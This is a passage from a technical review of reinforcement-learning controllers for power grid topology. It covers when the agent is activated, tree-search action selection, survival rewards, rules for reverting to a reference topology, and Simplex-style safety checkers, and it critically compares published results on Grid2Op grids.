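Lan and colleagues based their warning flag on the loading one step ahead if nobody acted, rather than on the present loading. Van der Sar and colleagues found the same method in several later agents. An observer can also run a contingency check, which tests what would happen if a component failed. The table compares the three approaches at 17:00 on the little grid with its short and long town lines, using an activation threshold of 0.95. For the contingency check, a state is unsafe if losing either town line would overload the other.

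| What the observer checks | Power flows per step on a grid with 186 lines | Label at 17:00 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present loadings | None | Safe, at 90% | Anything that changes before the next reading |
| Simulated next step | 1 | Unsafe, at a forecast 97% | Forecast errors and unplanned faults |
| Loss of each line | 186 | Unsafe, at 139% if the short line fails | Several failures at once, chain reactions |

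Simulating the next step requires one power flow calculation and would have activated the controller five minutes earlier in this example, but the benefit depends on the forecast. Dorfer and colleagues note that the agent's simulator contains only predictions of demand, generation and weather, so its accuracy varies. If it predicted 145 MW instead of the actual 150 MW, the short line would appear to reach only 94%, and the observer would label the state safe. Lan and colleagues did not compare their flag with one based only on current loadings, so their results don't show how much the forecast added.

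A control room's real-time contingency analysis already provides most of what a contingency observer would need. However, *Sensitivity Factors based Transmission Network Topology Control for Violation Relief* (2019) notes that simulating every contingency may take too long. Its method acts only on contingencies that would push a line above its short-term emergency rating, a higher limit that the line can tolerate briefly. An observer could use the same filter to avoid activating the controller for every small violation of N-1 security.

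A learned predictor might make looking ahead faster. Dogoulis and Cordy trained a neural network to predict ρ_max one step after a given action, and used its predictions to rank the options. On a 36-substation grid, their complete controller took 0.9 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 184 milliseconds for a method that simulated the candidates one by one. The same network could serve as an observer by predicting the result of doing nothing, but they did not test it in that role, and their own observer uses the present loadings. A learned observer would add a source of error, since the network could underestimate the loading in unfamiliar states.

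### How the observer fails

An observer can fail even when the learned controller is good, and engineers can't tell why from the survival figure alone. They need a log of ρ_max, the line it came from, the label, the action and the topology at each step.

When the observer misses a danger, the log contains an overload or disconnection with no activation shortly before it, and the preceding values of ρ_max help explain why. If ρ_max rose steadily, say through 0.96 and 0.98, the threshold was probably too high or the remedy too slow. If it jumped from 0.60 to 1.20 in one step, a line or generator probably failed, and no sensible threshold on present loadings would have given a warning. If the grid collapsed while ρ_max stayed low, the observer was measuring the wrong quantity.

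When the agent is activated needlessly, the log contains a long series of steps labelled "unsafe" that posed little danger. The agent often does nothing or picks an action that leaves the topology unchanged, and van der Sar and colleagues saw fewer of these redundant actions at higher thresholds. When it does switch something, the grid moves further from its reference topology while ρ_max hardly falls. In a simulator, engineers can check an activation by replaying the scenario from that step without the action. If no line exceeds its limit over the next few hours, the agent was not needed. On a real grid, they can only estimate this with a simulation.

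Rapid switching back and forth happens when the thresholds for acting and reverting are too close together. At 17:10 in the little grid, the split substation keeps the short line at 80%. If the revert threshold were 0.85 instead of 0.60, the fixed rule would immediately rejoin the busbars, and the short line would return to 97%. The observer would then activate the controller, which would split the substation again. Rejoining multiplies the highest loading by 97/80, or about 1.21, so the revert threshold has to be below 0.95/1.21 ≈ 0.78 to prevent the cycle. This limit holds only while each power station's share of production stays the same.

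In the log, the same substation alternates between two configurations, often at regular intervals set by the waiting time before equipment can operate again. The agent can still survive every step, but the wear may matter on a real grid. Marchesini and colleagues note that engineers disagree about how often equipment can safely switch. A wider gap between the activation and revert thresholds helps, as does a minimum time between reversions, which van der Sar and colleagues found in the code of Dorfer and colleagues' agent. Zetto and colleagues activated their agent at 0.98 and saw more sudden drops in performance during training when the revert threshold was above 0.85. They attribute the drops to late intervention, but too narrow a gap could also explain them.

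Wrong measurements are particularly dangerous because ρ_max depends on a single line. Suppose the sensor on the short line sticks at its 17:00 value of 90 MW. At 17:05 the real flow is 97 MW, but the observer still calculates 90% and labels the state safe. The other measurements reveal the error, because the power stations send 150 MW into the substation while the readings on the two town lines add up to only 90 + 53 = 143 MW. Power cannot disappear at a junction, so one of the readings must be wrong. In the log, a stuck sensor shows up as a value that stays exactly constant while neighbouring values change, along with a growing mismatch at the substation.

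Missing measurements can lead the observer to label an unsafe state safe without raising an error. Some software replaces a missing value with zero, so that line no longer affects ρ_max. In many programming languages, a comparison with a missing number is false, so the test "ρ_max > 0.95" fails and the observer labels the state safe. The log then shows a gap or a zero on a line that was carrying power a moment earlier, or ρ_max switching to a different line. The observer needs a third label, "unknown", for these cases. Holding the present configuration and alerting the operator is safer than activating the learned controller, which would receive the same faulty data.

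Deliberately altered data can have the same effects. The same consistency checks catch careless changes but may miss false readings that agree with one another, so the observer also needs some measurements from a separate channel.

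## Choosing an action by how long the system then stays stable

Once the stability observer labels a state unsafe, the learned controller has to choose an action. The simplest rule, usually called greedy, is to simulate every action and choose the one that gives the lowest ρ_max five minutes later. That action can turn out badly over the next few hours, so Dorfer and colleagues built a controller that looks for the action after which the grid can keep running longest.

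Suppose a grid reaches step 100 with a line at 99% and has three switching actions available. The numbers are invented.

| First action | ρ_max one step later | Next unsafe step | Furthest step reached with follow-up actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 105 | 108, then blackout |
| B | 0.90 | 113 | 125 |
| C | 0.97 | 103 | 144 |

The greedy rule picks A, which relieves the line most but leads to a configuration from which no later action can keep the grid safe. A rule that counted only the safe steps right after the first action would pick B. Dorfer and colleagues' rule picks C, which barely helps at first but makes a second switching action possible at step 103, and that action keeps the grid safe for another 40 steps. On their simulated grid, the controller relieved a line between substations 54 and 58 by splitting substation 48 and, five minutes later, substation 55, with no need for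 redispatching.

### A search tree that leaves out the quiet hours

The method adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which explores a tree of possible futures. The root is the present state, each branch is an action, and the node at its end is the resulting state. A neural network prioritizes which branches to explore and is trained on the results of the search.

Most time steps on a power grid need no action, unlike in chess, where every move is a decision. Dorfer and colleagues therefore build a search tree whose nodes are only critical states, those their Grid State Observer labels unsafe. After each simulated action, the simulation runs until the grid becomes unsafe again, and that state becomes the next node. One branch can cover five minutes or a whole day, so even a shallow tree can cover a long period.

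With all 72,958 switching actions the tree would be far too wide. A preliminary brute-force search picked out the 2,000 most useful ones, and the controller chooses only among those. That still leaves 4 million ways to take two actions in a row, so the search adds one node at a time where it looks most promising. Starting at the root, it repeatedly follows the action a with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

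Q(s,a) is the average value found so far below that action, P(s,a) is the probability the network assigns to it, N(s,a) is the number of earlier visits, and the constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a node 16 times. An action with a probability of 0.5 and nine visits gets a bonus of 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.2. An untried action with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.1 × 4/1 = 0.4, so the search tries it next unless its Q is more than 0.2 below the first action's.

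Each new node needs a starting value. AlphaZero gets it from a trained network, but Dorfer and colleagues found that a simple estimate gave better and steadier results on their modest hardware. It assumes that the present reward will continue for a long time:

$$v_t = \sum_{j=t}^{t+h} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_t.$$

The reward itself is

$$r = e^{-u-0.5\,n_{\text{off}}}, \qquad u = \begin{cases}\max(\rho_{\max}-0.5,\,0) & \text{if } \rho_{\max}\le 1,\\ \sum_{i:\,\rho_i>1}(\rho_i-0.5) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

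where n_off is the number of lines out of service because of an overload or the agent's own actions. In the small grid with two town lines, splitting the substation brings ρ_max down from 97% to 80% and raises the reward from e^(−0.47) ≈ 0.63 to e^(−0.30) ≈ 0.74.

### When the search stops

A full search takes a lot of computing time, so Dorfer and colleagues stop it once it has found enough recovery states. A recovery state is one from which the grid runs safely for at least a set number of steps before it needs another intervention. In their example, the minimum is 10 steps (50 minutes), and the search stops once the tree contains more than 6 different recovery states. It also stops if a branch reaches the end of the episode.

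The controller then finds the node furthest ahead in time, traces its branch back to the root and takes the first action on that branch, which is action 1646 in the paper's example tree. AlphaZero normally takes the action it has visited most often, but visit counts mean little when the search stops early.

In the invented example, action B leads directly to a recovery state because 12 safe steps follow it. Action C does not, because the grid becomes unsafe after two steps, but the second action on its branch leads to one. The controller still chooses C because the final choice depends only on the furthest step.

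To count as a recovery state, a state only has to keep the grid safe for 50 minutes in one simulated future. Unlike the recoverable states of control theory, recovery states carry no guarantee, and it may be impossible to keep the grid safe after those 50 minutes.

Each chosen action becomes a training example for the network, which learns to predict what the search would pick. Better predictions then shorten later searches. During training, average survival rose from just over 65% to 75%, while the search looked further ahead and needed fewer simulations before stopping. Training ran on 64 ordinary processor cores and one graphics card, compared with more than 5,000 specialised chips for the original AlphaZero.

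### Results on the 118-substation grid

The approach won the 2022 WCCI competition. Dorfer and colleagues' own evaluation used 52 held-out weeks on that competition's simulated grid. They ran each week against an opponent with ten random seeds, for a total of 520 episodes. The power column gives redispatching plus curtailment, averaged over the steps survived, and the time column gives the average time per step on a single processor core.

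| Controller | Steps survived | Redispatching and curtailment (MW) | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 19.2% | 0 | 8.9 |
| Redispatching and curtailment only | 74.5% | 988.6 | 31.0 |
| Network's first choice | 50.4% | 0 | 13.4 |
| Greedy simulation of the 2,000 actions | 61.1% | 0 | 153.3 |
| Best of the network's top 25, after simulation | 65.3% | 0 | 34.2 |
| Full search with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | 0 | 1,714.2 |
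| Network's top 5 combined with redispatching and curtailment | 82.1% | 396.2 | 53.3 |

On its own, the network does worse than greedy simulation. Simulating its top 25 suggestions adds 15 percentage points and beats the greedy method, even though the greedy method tests 80 times as many actions. Both methods finally choose the action that leaves the least congestion in simulation, so the advantage must come from the network's shortlist. The network has apparently learned to leave out some actions that look best for five minutes but cause trouble later.

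The combined controller first checks whether a switching action or redispatching alone would bring every line below 98%. If both would, it switches, because switching is cheaper. If neither would, it works out a redispatching plan for each of the network's top five switching actions and picks the best pair. The network's top-ranked action was in the best pair only 65% of the time, probably because the network was trained without redispatching.

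The combined controller lasted longer than one limited to redispatching and curtailment, and it used about 40% as much of those two actions. This is probably the most useful result in the table for a grid operator, because the controller could run in real time and the result shows that switching can replace much, but not all, of the expensive intervention.

### What knowledge of the future does to the 76.9%

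The full search ran on the actual future of each test episode, which no control room can know. It had access to future demand and wind, and presumably also to which line the opponent would disconnect next. If a line was due to fail at 14:35, the search could reject every configuration that depended on it.

The 11.6-point gap between the full search and the top-25 method comes partly from looking several actions ahead and partly from knowing what will happen, and the experiment can't separate the two. Dorfer and colleagues present the full search's result as a theoretical upper bound for switching, but a more thorough search with the same foresight might do better, since this one used only 2,000 of the 72,958 actions and stopped early. Even with perfect foresight, the search failed to keep the grid running for 23% of the test period, which suggests that switching alone won't be enough.

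A fair test would run the same search on forecasts. According to Grid2Op's documentation, the built-in forecast on the 2022 grid covers only one step, which is too short to check for 10 safe steps. On the 2023 grid it covers 12 steps, or one hour. A search there could find recovery states like those in the example, but only if the whole branch fit within that hour.

In *A hybrid curriculum learning and tree search approach for network topology control*, Meppelink, Rajaei and Cremer (2025) later found a much smaller advantage for search. They used the same simulated grid and 52 test weeks, with five seeds and only 100 actions. Their controller, which also takes the action that leads to the longest-lasting safe state, survived 5% longer than greedy simulation of the same actions. They don't say which forecasts the search used, so even this gain may come partly from foresight.

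Meppelink and colleagues also found that a better network can make the search worse. Their further-trained network beat an earlier version when each was tested by simulating its top 25 suggestions, but the search did better with the earlier version. The further-trained network spread its probability over more actions, so a limit of 150 simulations produced a wide, shallow tree. Most effective actions were within four lines of the overload, and adding a bonus for actions near it gave similar survival with about 15% fewer simulations.

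### Rewarding survival and nothing else

The tree search picks the branch that keeps the grid in operation longest, but Dorfer and colleagues' reward is higher when line loading is lower. Zetto and colleagues tested a reward that is also based only on survival time. The agent gets 1 for every step the grid stays in operation and 0 for a blackout or an illegal action. Without discounting, the total reward is the number of steps survived.

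The experiments used a simulated 14-substation grid with episodes of 8,064 steps (28 days). The AlphaZero agent survived 98.43% of the period with the survival reward, compared with 92.83% with the original reward. The best model-free agent, a refined version of PPO that learns without a tree search, reached 91.80%. The survival reward also made the AlphaZero agent's results vary less between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 515 steps instead of 1,323.

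More complicated rewards did worse. A reward for low energy losses reached 6,705 steps (83%), and a weighted mix of operating cost, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the reference topology reached 4,484 (56%).

Zetto and colleagues think detailed rewards misdirect the search, because a branch that raises loading for a while may contain the switching action that saves the grid. For example, if an agent in the small grid could lower ρ_max from 97% to 80% only by disconnecting a line, the original reward would fall from 0.63 to e^(−0.80) ≈ 0.45, even if the change kept the grid running for days. With the survival reward, every surviving state gets the same starting value, so the search mainly identifies which branches end in a blackout.

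The benefit may be limited to tree search. In the PPO experiments that compared activation thresholds, replacing the reward for spare capacity with a constant reward per step raised survival only from 87.31% to 87.83%.

One weakness of a survival reward is that a grid at 60% scores the same as one at 97% if both survive the simulation. The reward reflects N-1 security only if failures happen in training, and Zetto and colleagues did not test it on a grid with an opponent. Brief overloads and redispatching costs don't affect it either, so a designer who cares about them has to limit them another way, for example by ruling out certain actions before the search begins.

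### What the other design choices changed

Zetto and colleagues also varied the rest of the design, one part at a time. Most changes affected the speed and steadiness of training more than the final result:

- **Measurements:** An agent that received only the line loadings peaked at 7,340 steps, and one that received everything Grid2Op offers peaked at 7,287. The agent with less data learned faster and more steadily.
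- **Actions:** Removing only duplicate configurations left 203 actions and worked best. Stricter filters that left 142 or 82 actions did worse, probably because they removed unusual configurations that the agent needed in emergencies.
- **Guidance:** A search that ignored the network reached 7,220 steps after 25 million training steps. The original guided version reached 7,250 but needed far more training. Replacing the simple value estimate with a learned one made training so slow that it covered only 20 to 30 million steps in 72 hours.
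- **Stopping rule:** Requiring anything from 10 to 200 safe steps for a recovery state made little difference to the final survival time.

If an unguided search produces nearly the same controller, much of the skill may come from the simulator and the search rather than the learned policy, as Zetto and colleagues suggest. But the small grid favours unguided search, which can try all 203 possible first actions within its limit of 250 simulations but couldn't try 2,000.

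The search also needed about 40 million training steps, while the refined PPO agent needed about 100,000. These counts may not be equivalent, because PPO experiments with an activation threshold often count only the steps at which the agent acts. The search probably still needed far more computation.

### Where the 98.43% comes from

Zetto and colleagues do not say whether their search used the true future, but it almost certainly did during training, because a recovery state in their standard setup requires 200 safe steps, or nearly 17 hours, while the built-in forecast on grids older than the 2023 one reaches only five minutes ahead. Using the true future is legitimate in training because a simulator can replay a recorded month as often as needed.

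It would matter much more if the search also ran during the test, but the results for the unguided version suggest that it did not. A search that ignores the network can't improve as the network learns, yet this version took 25 million training steps to reach its best result. The curves probably show the trained network choosing actions by itself, without looking ahead. If so, the 98.43% is a fairer figure than Dorfer and colleagues' 76.9%, although it was also achieved on a much easier grid.

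The paper contradicts itself about the test data. Its description of the method says that 10% of the 1,004 scenarios were held out to measure performance, but the results caption refers to 101 training scenarios. Since 10% of 1,004 is about 100, these are probably the held-out scenarios, mislabeled.

A more certain problem is that Zetto and colleagues report peak scores. They took the best average reached at any point in each of four training runs, then averaged the four. Scores fluctuate during training, so the highest one is partly luck. A stricter test would be to choose the best version of the agent on one set of scenarios and report its score on another. The comparison with PPO is less affected because PPO's figure is also an average of four peaks.

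Zetto and colleagues also left out a greedy controller, which is a serious omission on such a small grid. In the experiments on activation thresholds, a greedy agent that simulated all 133 actions completed every held-out scenario on a 14-substation grid without an opponent. That version of the grid may have been easier, since an agent that did nothing survived 20.90% of the period there, compared with 10.5% in their tests. Even so, we can't conclude from the 98.43% that tree search beats trying every action once.

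### Cheaper ways to choose

Greedy simulation needs no training and is easy to explain to an operator. On the 14-substation grid, it took about 370 milliseconds each time the agent was activated, which is negligible in a five-minute step. But this time grows with the number of actions, and the method considers only the next step. When an opponent disconnected lines, the same agent kept the grid running for only 9% of the period.

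Dogoulis and Cordy keep the one-step view but replace most of the simulation with their neural network's predictions of ρ_max. It is a graph neural network, which processes the grid as a network of busbars and lines, and they train it on simulated actions in dangerous states. They then turn its prediction R(a) for each action into a probability:

$$p(a) \propto e^{-R(a)/\tau}.$$

This is a Gibbs distribution, which in physics gives low-energy states a higher probability. The temperature τ sets how strongly it favours actions with low predicted loadings. Suppose the network correctly predicts the loadings of 0.72, 0.90 and 0.97 for actions A, B and C in the invented example. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities of choosing them are 80%, 13% and 7%.

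The controller keeps only the K actions with the lowest predicted loading. A second network, trained with PPO, scores these by their long-term reward, and the controller combines the two judgements:

$$\text{score}(a) = \ell(a) - \beta\,\frac{R(a)}{\tau},$$

where ℓ(a) is the learned score and β sets the weight of the prediction. With β = 1, action C overtakes A only if its learned score is more than 2.5 higher. The prediction therefore serves as a prior, a starting opinion that the learned policy can overrule.

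Dogoulis and Cordy tested the method on three simulated grids, using five unseen weeks of 2,017 steps for each grid. The reference method in the last column is greedy simulation on the two smaller grids and LJN on the largest. LJN is a specialised agent adapted from the 2023 competition winner and restricted here to switching.

| Grid | Actions | Shortlist (K) | Steps survived, PPO alone | Steps survived, Gibbs prior | Time per step, Gibbs prior and reference (ms) |
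|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 209 | 64 | 1,679 | 2,017 | 0.032 and 0.190 |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | 512 | 1,391 | 1,774 | 0.924 and 184 |
| 118 substations | 73,357 | 512 | 113 | 435 | 32.4 and 81.5 |

On the smallest grid, the method matched the greedy agent and survived every step. On the middle-sized grid, it earned 94.6% of the greedy agent's reward. The times in the table are probably averages that include the many steps when the controller is idle, because otherwise the greedy agent would have simulated each of its 66,978 actions in less than three millionths of a second. If so, both methods would take much longer than the table suggests when a line is in danger.

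On the largest grid, the prior almost quadrupled PPO's survival time, but only to 22% of the week. LJN reached 718 steps, or 36%. Part of the gap may be because Dogoulis and Cordy's controller made only one change at a time, though this grid's rules allow several per step. Each grid had five test weeks, so a single early blackout can also lower an average by almost 20 percentage points.

The shortlist has the same weakness as greedy simulation. It ranks actions by the loading five minutes later, so an action like C, which prepares the grid for a better second move, comes near the bottom. Among tens of thousands of actions, such an action could easily fall outside the top 512, and the long-term network would then never score it.

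## Returning to a known stable configuration

A switching action stays in force after the overload it relieved has passed, and it may be a poor fit for the next day's flows. In the small grid with a short and a long line to the town, splitting the substation helped because the two power stations were producing 80 and 70 MW. Suppose the substation is still split the next morning, when the town uses 125 MW and the stations produce 105 and 20 MW. The short line then has to carry the first station's whole output, which loads it to 105% of its capacity. With the busbars joined, the short line would carry 81 MW and the long line 44 MW.

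Configurations left over from earlier switching also tend to be fragile. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) counted 178 distinct switching actions on a simulated 14-substation grid. Of these, 105 leave a busbar with a single line, and losing that line can cut off a generator or a town.

Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024) explain in *HUGO* that a controller's successive changes may each help at the time but become unstable in combination. They also note that Grid2Op's power flow solver sometimes finds no solution when the grid is far from its original topology, which ends the episode.

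Many controllers therefore have a return rule, which moves the grid back to its reference topology once the danger has passed. The rule is based on the assumption that the grid is most robust in that topology, which is plausible because joined busbars give power more parallel paths. According to Marchesini and colleagues, human operators also prefer to keep the starting topology in normal conditions.

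### One substation at a time

The details differ between controllers, but a typical rule runs like this:

1. Check that ρ_max is below the revert threshold.
2. Simulate restoring each substation that differs from the reference topology.
3. Discard any change that would overload a line, and carry out the one that leaves the lowest ρ_max.
4. Repeat at the next step, until the grid is back in its reference topology or no acceptable change remains.

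Suppose two substations, A and B, are split and ρ_max is 0.55. In simulation, restoring B raises ρ_max to 1.04 and restoring A raises it to 0.62, so the software restores A. Five minutes later it simulates restoring B again, gets 0.58, and restores B too. Restoring A first made it safe to restore B. If restoring each substation alone had overloaded a line, the rule would have restored neither, even if restoring both together was safe.

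It is less obvious how strict the simulated check should be. De Mol and colleagues allow a return if every line stays below 90% loading. Van der Sar and colleagues allow one only if it improves on the action already planned, which on a quiet grid is to do nothing. If "improves" means a lower ρ_max, their rule would have left the little grid split at 22:00, because rejoining the busbars raised ρ_max from 0.50 to 0.58. Yet only the joined grid could survive the loss of either town line. A check on present loadings alone can therefore block the returns that most improve N-1 security.

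### When to return

Van der Sar and colleagues found revert thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95 in published controllers. The average of 0.89 is close to the average activation threshold of 0.93.

A wider gap between the revert and activation thresholds leaves room for demand to rise again. With the revert threshold at 0.60 and the stations' shares unchanged, rejoining the busbars in the little grid puts the short line at no more than about 73%, well below the activation threshold of 0.95. If the designer instead drops the gap, and allows any return that leaves the line below 95% in simulation, a small change in demand can undo the return. When evening demand dips from 150 to 146 MW, the simulated loading is 94.4% and the busbars rejoin. If demand then recovers to 148 MW, the line reaches 95.7% and the learned controller has to split the substation again. However, a wide gap keeps the grid in a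 fragile configuration for more hours.

Dorfer and colleagues' code sets a minimum time between returns, which limits the damage when the thresholds are badly chosen. With a minimum of one hour, for example, the grid can return at most 24 times a day.

De Mol and colleagues return the grid to a known stable configuration only between 3 and 6 a.m., when demand is low. This nearly rules out rapid switching back and forth, but a substation split at 7 a.m. stays split for at least 20 hours unless the learned controller restores it sooner. All their controllers used this rule, so their comparisons don't show how much it helped.

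Some designers get a similar effect in training by splitting long scenarios into single days, each starting from the reference topology. But the simulator skips the switching steps that a real grid would need to return to that topology.

### How much the rule helps

Van der Sar and colleagues measured the effect of the rule on the simulated 14-substation grid, using PPO agents with an activation threshold of 0.95. They trained agents without the rule and with three revert thresholds, then tested every agent in all four settings. The table gives the average number of steps survived without an opponent, over five random seeds.

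| Revert threshold in the test | Trained without the rule | Trained at 0.80 | Trained at 0.90 | Trained at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.31% | 72.90% | 58.87% | 62.72% |
| 0.80 | 87.64% | 87.50% | 89.88% | 91.02% |
| 0.90 | 87.04% | 89.49% | 93.45% | 93.90% |
| 0.95 | 87.47% | 88.42% | 94.24% | 92.97% |

The best combination, 0.90 in training and 0.95 in the test, raised survival from 87.31% to 94.24%. Picking the best of 16 results slightly overstates the gain, but neighbouring combinations in the table did nearly as well. The best combination worked without a gap between the revert and activation thresholds, presumably because the simulated check blocked most harmful returns. Zetto and colleagues' agent trained more steadily with lower revert thresholds, so the best value probably depends on the rest of the controller.

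Adding the rule to an agent that had trained without it changed almost nothing, so returning to the reference topology can't by itself explain the gain. More likely, an agent that trains with the rule meets most of its problems near that topology and gets better at solving them there. This fits the first row of the table, where the same agents ran without the rule, ended up in configurations they had rarely seen, and survival fell to between 59% and 73%. An engineer who switches off the rule on a controller trained with it, perhaps to reduce wear on the equipment, could make that controller perform much worse than one that never had the rule.

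When an opponent disconnected lines, the rule raised survival from 5.74% to at best 6.46%. For agents trained with the rule but run without it, survival was only about 2.6%, barely better than doing nothing.

The benefit also shrinks when the controller has other improvements. Van der Sar and colleagues combined their best settings in one agent, which survived 96.85% of the period with the rule and 95.15% without it. Its activation threshold was 0.99, and without the rule it used about 7 different actions, compared with 28 for the original agent, so it probably left fewer changes to undo.

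### Larger grids

Marchesini and colleagues built a simpler recovery rule into RL2Grid. Whenever every line is below 95% of its capacity, the rule restores one substation per step, starting with the one that differs most from its original configuration. They compared it with the idle rule, which does nothing under the same condition.

On the 14-substation grid, agents did worse when they returned to the stable configuration than when they idled. The average share of a month they survived fell from 0.99 to 0.97 for PPO, from 0.86 to 0.74 for DQN, and from 0.56 to 0.16 for SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour during training. One possible reason is that the rule uses the same 95% threshold for acting and returning, which can make the agent switch rapidly between the two.

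On one grid with 36 substations and two with 118, returning to the original topology was better in all nine comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.01. The largest gain was for PPO on the 36-substation grid, from 0.17 to 0.29. Marchesini and colleagues argue that an agent with many possible actions has trouble learning to restore the original topology on its own, so a fixed rule helps more as grids grow. These grids also have planned maintenance, and two of them have random line faults, so the controller has more temporary fixes to undo. The comparison may understate the benefit, because computing the return steps used some of the limited training time. Still, no agent on the larger grids survived even a third of the month.

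### When the reference topology is the wrong target

Planners choose the reference topology for a grid with all its lines in service. Suppose the town in the little grid normally has a third line, identical to the long one. At 150 MW, the short line then carries only 72 MW. If a storm takes out the third line for a week, the short line's loading returns to 97% every evening with the busbars joined. The controller splits the substation each evening, and the return rule rejoins it each night. Keeping it split all week would avoid the switching, but then the loss of one more line would cut off a power station, even at night, when the joined grid could withstand that loss.

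Lehna and colleagues therefore give their controller several targets. They ran a greedy agent through many simulated weeks on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition and counted the steps it spent in each topology without needing to act. The 500 topologies with the highest counts became the targets.

The controller's action depends on ρ_max. Above 0.95, the learned agent picks a change at a single substation. Between 0.85 and 0.95, the software works out which substations it would have to switch for each of the 500 targets and simulates the result. If a target would bring ρ_max below 0.85, the software stores the necessary changes and carries them out one per step. Below 0.80, the usual return rule applies.

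The test covered 52 held-out weeks with 20 random seeds and an opponent. The competition score is 0 for doing nothing and 80 for surviving every scenario, with up to 20 more points for low costs.

| Controller | Average score | Median steps survived, out of 2,016 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 229 |
| Learned agent, active above 0.85 | 33.07 | 806 |
| Learned agent, active above 0.95 | 37.13 | 988 |
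| Same agent with target topologies | 41.26 | 1,232 |

The return rule can't explain the gain, since both learned agents without targets also had it. Earlier action can't explain it either, since the agent that simply started at 0.85 did worse. But the controller with targets also simulated up to 500 extra options, some of which changed several substations at once, and this could explain the gain. A comparison with 500 randomly chosen topologies would show whether the targets are unusually robust. The counting method doesn't guarantee that they are, because a topology's count also rises when the agent happens to be in it during a quiet week.

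Most of the 50 most frequently used targets differed from the reference topology at only one or two substations, and none differed at more than four. Lehna and colleagues suggest using these small variations when lost lines make the reference topology unavailable. The opponent disconnected lines in their test, but they don't report results for those periods separately.

### A safe path to a safe state

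Returning to a safe configuration can still be dangerous if the grid passes through an unsafe state on the way. Lehna and colleagues' software checks a target configuration by simulating all the changes at once, although they happen one at a time on the grid.

*Machine Learning Solutions for a Stable Grid Recovery* (Verzi, Guttromson and Sorensen, 2022), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, studies the path a grid takes back to stability. It considers a grid in an emergency, operating outside the conditions that planners have checked. Some of the states it could enter are unstable, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Large changes are particularly risky because generators don't adjust in perfect step, so the grid passes through intermediate states that nobody has examined.

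Their agent changes generation rather than switching. At each step it raises or lowers the output of one of three generators by one notch, or leaves everything as it is. Each generator has 25 possible levels, which gives 15,625 states. Verzi and colleagues scored every state in advance on four measures:

- the voltages;
- the line flows;
- how long a short circuit can last before a generator falls out of step;
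- how quickly oscillations die down.

A state's overall score is the lowest of the four, so a good line loading score can't make up for a poor voltage score. The last two measures cover fast dynamics that Grid2Op leaves out.

The agents started from every state that was poor but not yet failing and had up to 50 steps to reach a state that was good on all four measures.

| Agent | Reached a secure state | Still in a poor state | Failed |
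|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| Greedy | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Learned (DQN) | 98.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The greedy agent compared the neighbouring states and always moved to the best one, so it sometimes got stuck but never failed. The learned agent rarely got stuck and ended up serving more demand on average (94.6% of the best possible, compared with 89.4% for the greedy agent). For an automatic return rule, the greedy agent's errors are much easier to accept, because an operator can take over a grid that is stuck in a poor state but still running.

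The results come from a very small model in which total demand automatically rose and fell with generation. On a real grid, lowering generation in this way would mean disconnecting customers. The greedy agent also relied on the precomputed scores, and calculating all four measures for every neighbouring state would take far longer on a large grid.

### Repeated returns in the log

An agent can have good survival figures even when its return rule works badly, so engineers should also count the returns. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests without an opponent, trained agents returned substations to the reference topology about twice per episode with a revert threshold of 0.80, and three or four times with 0.90 or 0.95. Episodes lasted around 7,000 steps, so the agents made roughly one return a week.

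Rapid switching back and forth suggests that the thresholds are too close together. A split and return at about the same hours every day suggests that the reference topology doesn't suit the present grid, as in the week without the third line. In that case, the engineer should check which lines are out of service before changing the thresholds.

The log should also include the topology depth, the number of substations that differ from the reference topology. If it stays above zero through several quiet nights, either the revert threshold is too low or the simulated check is rejecting every step back. If ρ_max jumps right after a return that looked safe in simulation, the forecast was probably wrong or a line failed at the same moment.

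## Checking each action before it is carried out

Most of the safeguards described so far either determine when the learned controller runs or undo its switching afterwards. Designers can also put a checker between the controller and the grid. The learned controller proposes an action, the checker predicts the result, and a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over if the predicted result is bad.

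Suppose the short line in the little grid is at 97% and the learned controller proposes disconnecting the long line. The checker simulates this, finds that all 150 MW would flow over the short line, and rejects the action. The fallback might then do nothing, split the substation or disconnect customers. The safety of the arrangement depends on what the checker tests and what the fallback can do.

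### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers had this problem long before neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty update could stop production. Running the software on three computers and taking a majority vote didn't help, because updating one computer had no effect and updating two let any new bug through. Their solution was the Simplex architecture, in which an unproven controller runs the plant and a simpler safety controller takes over if the plant gets too close to damage. In a demonstration, they let the audience insert bugs into software balancing an inverted pendulum, and the bugs did not degrade control of the pendulum.

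*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved the slow one correct but can't verify the other, which is much faster. They can still use the fast one, because it is easy to check that a list is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead.

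Control is harder because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's rule is to reject a command only if it might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its main flight software is new and complex, but the aircraft should stay within the range that a second controller based on the older 747's can handle.

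Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, brought a similar structure to machine learning, with every part learned. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy steers away from danger. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the discounted chance of breaking a limit after taking action a in state s:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t}\,c_t\Big],$$

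where c_t is 1 if the system breaks a limit at step t and 0 otherwise. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic first learns from recorded examples of violations, so the task policy doesn't have to cause them all itself.

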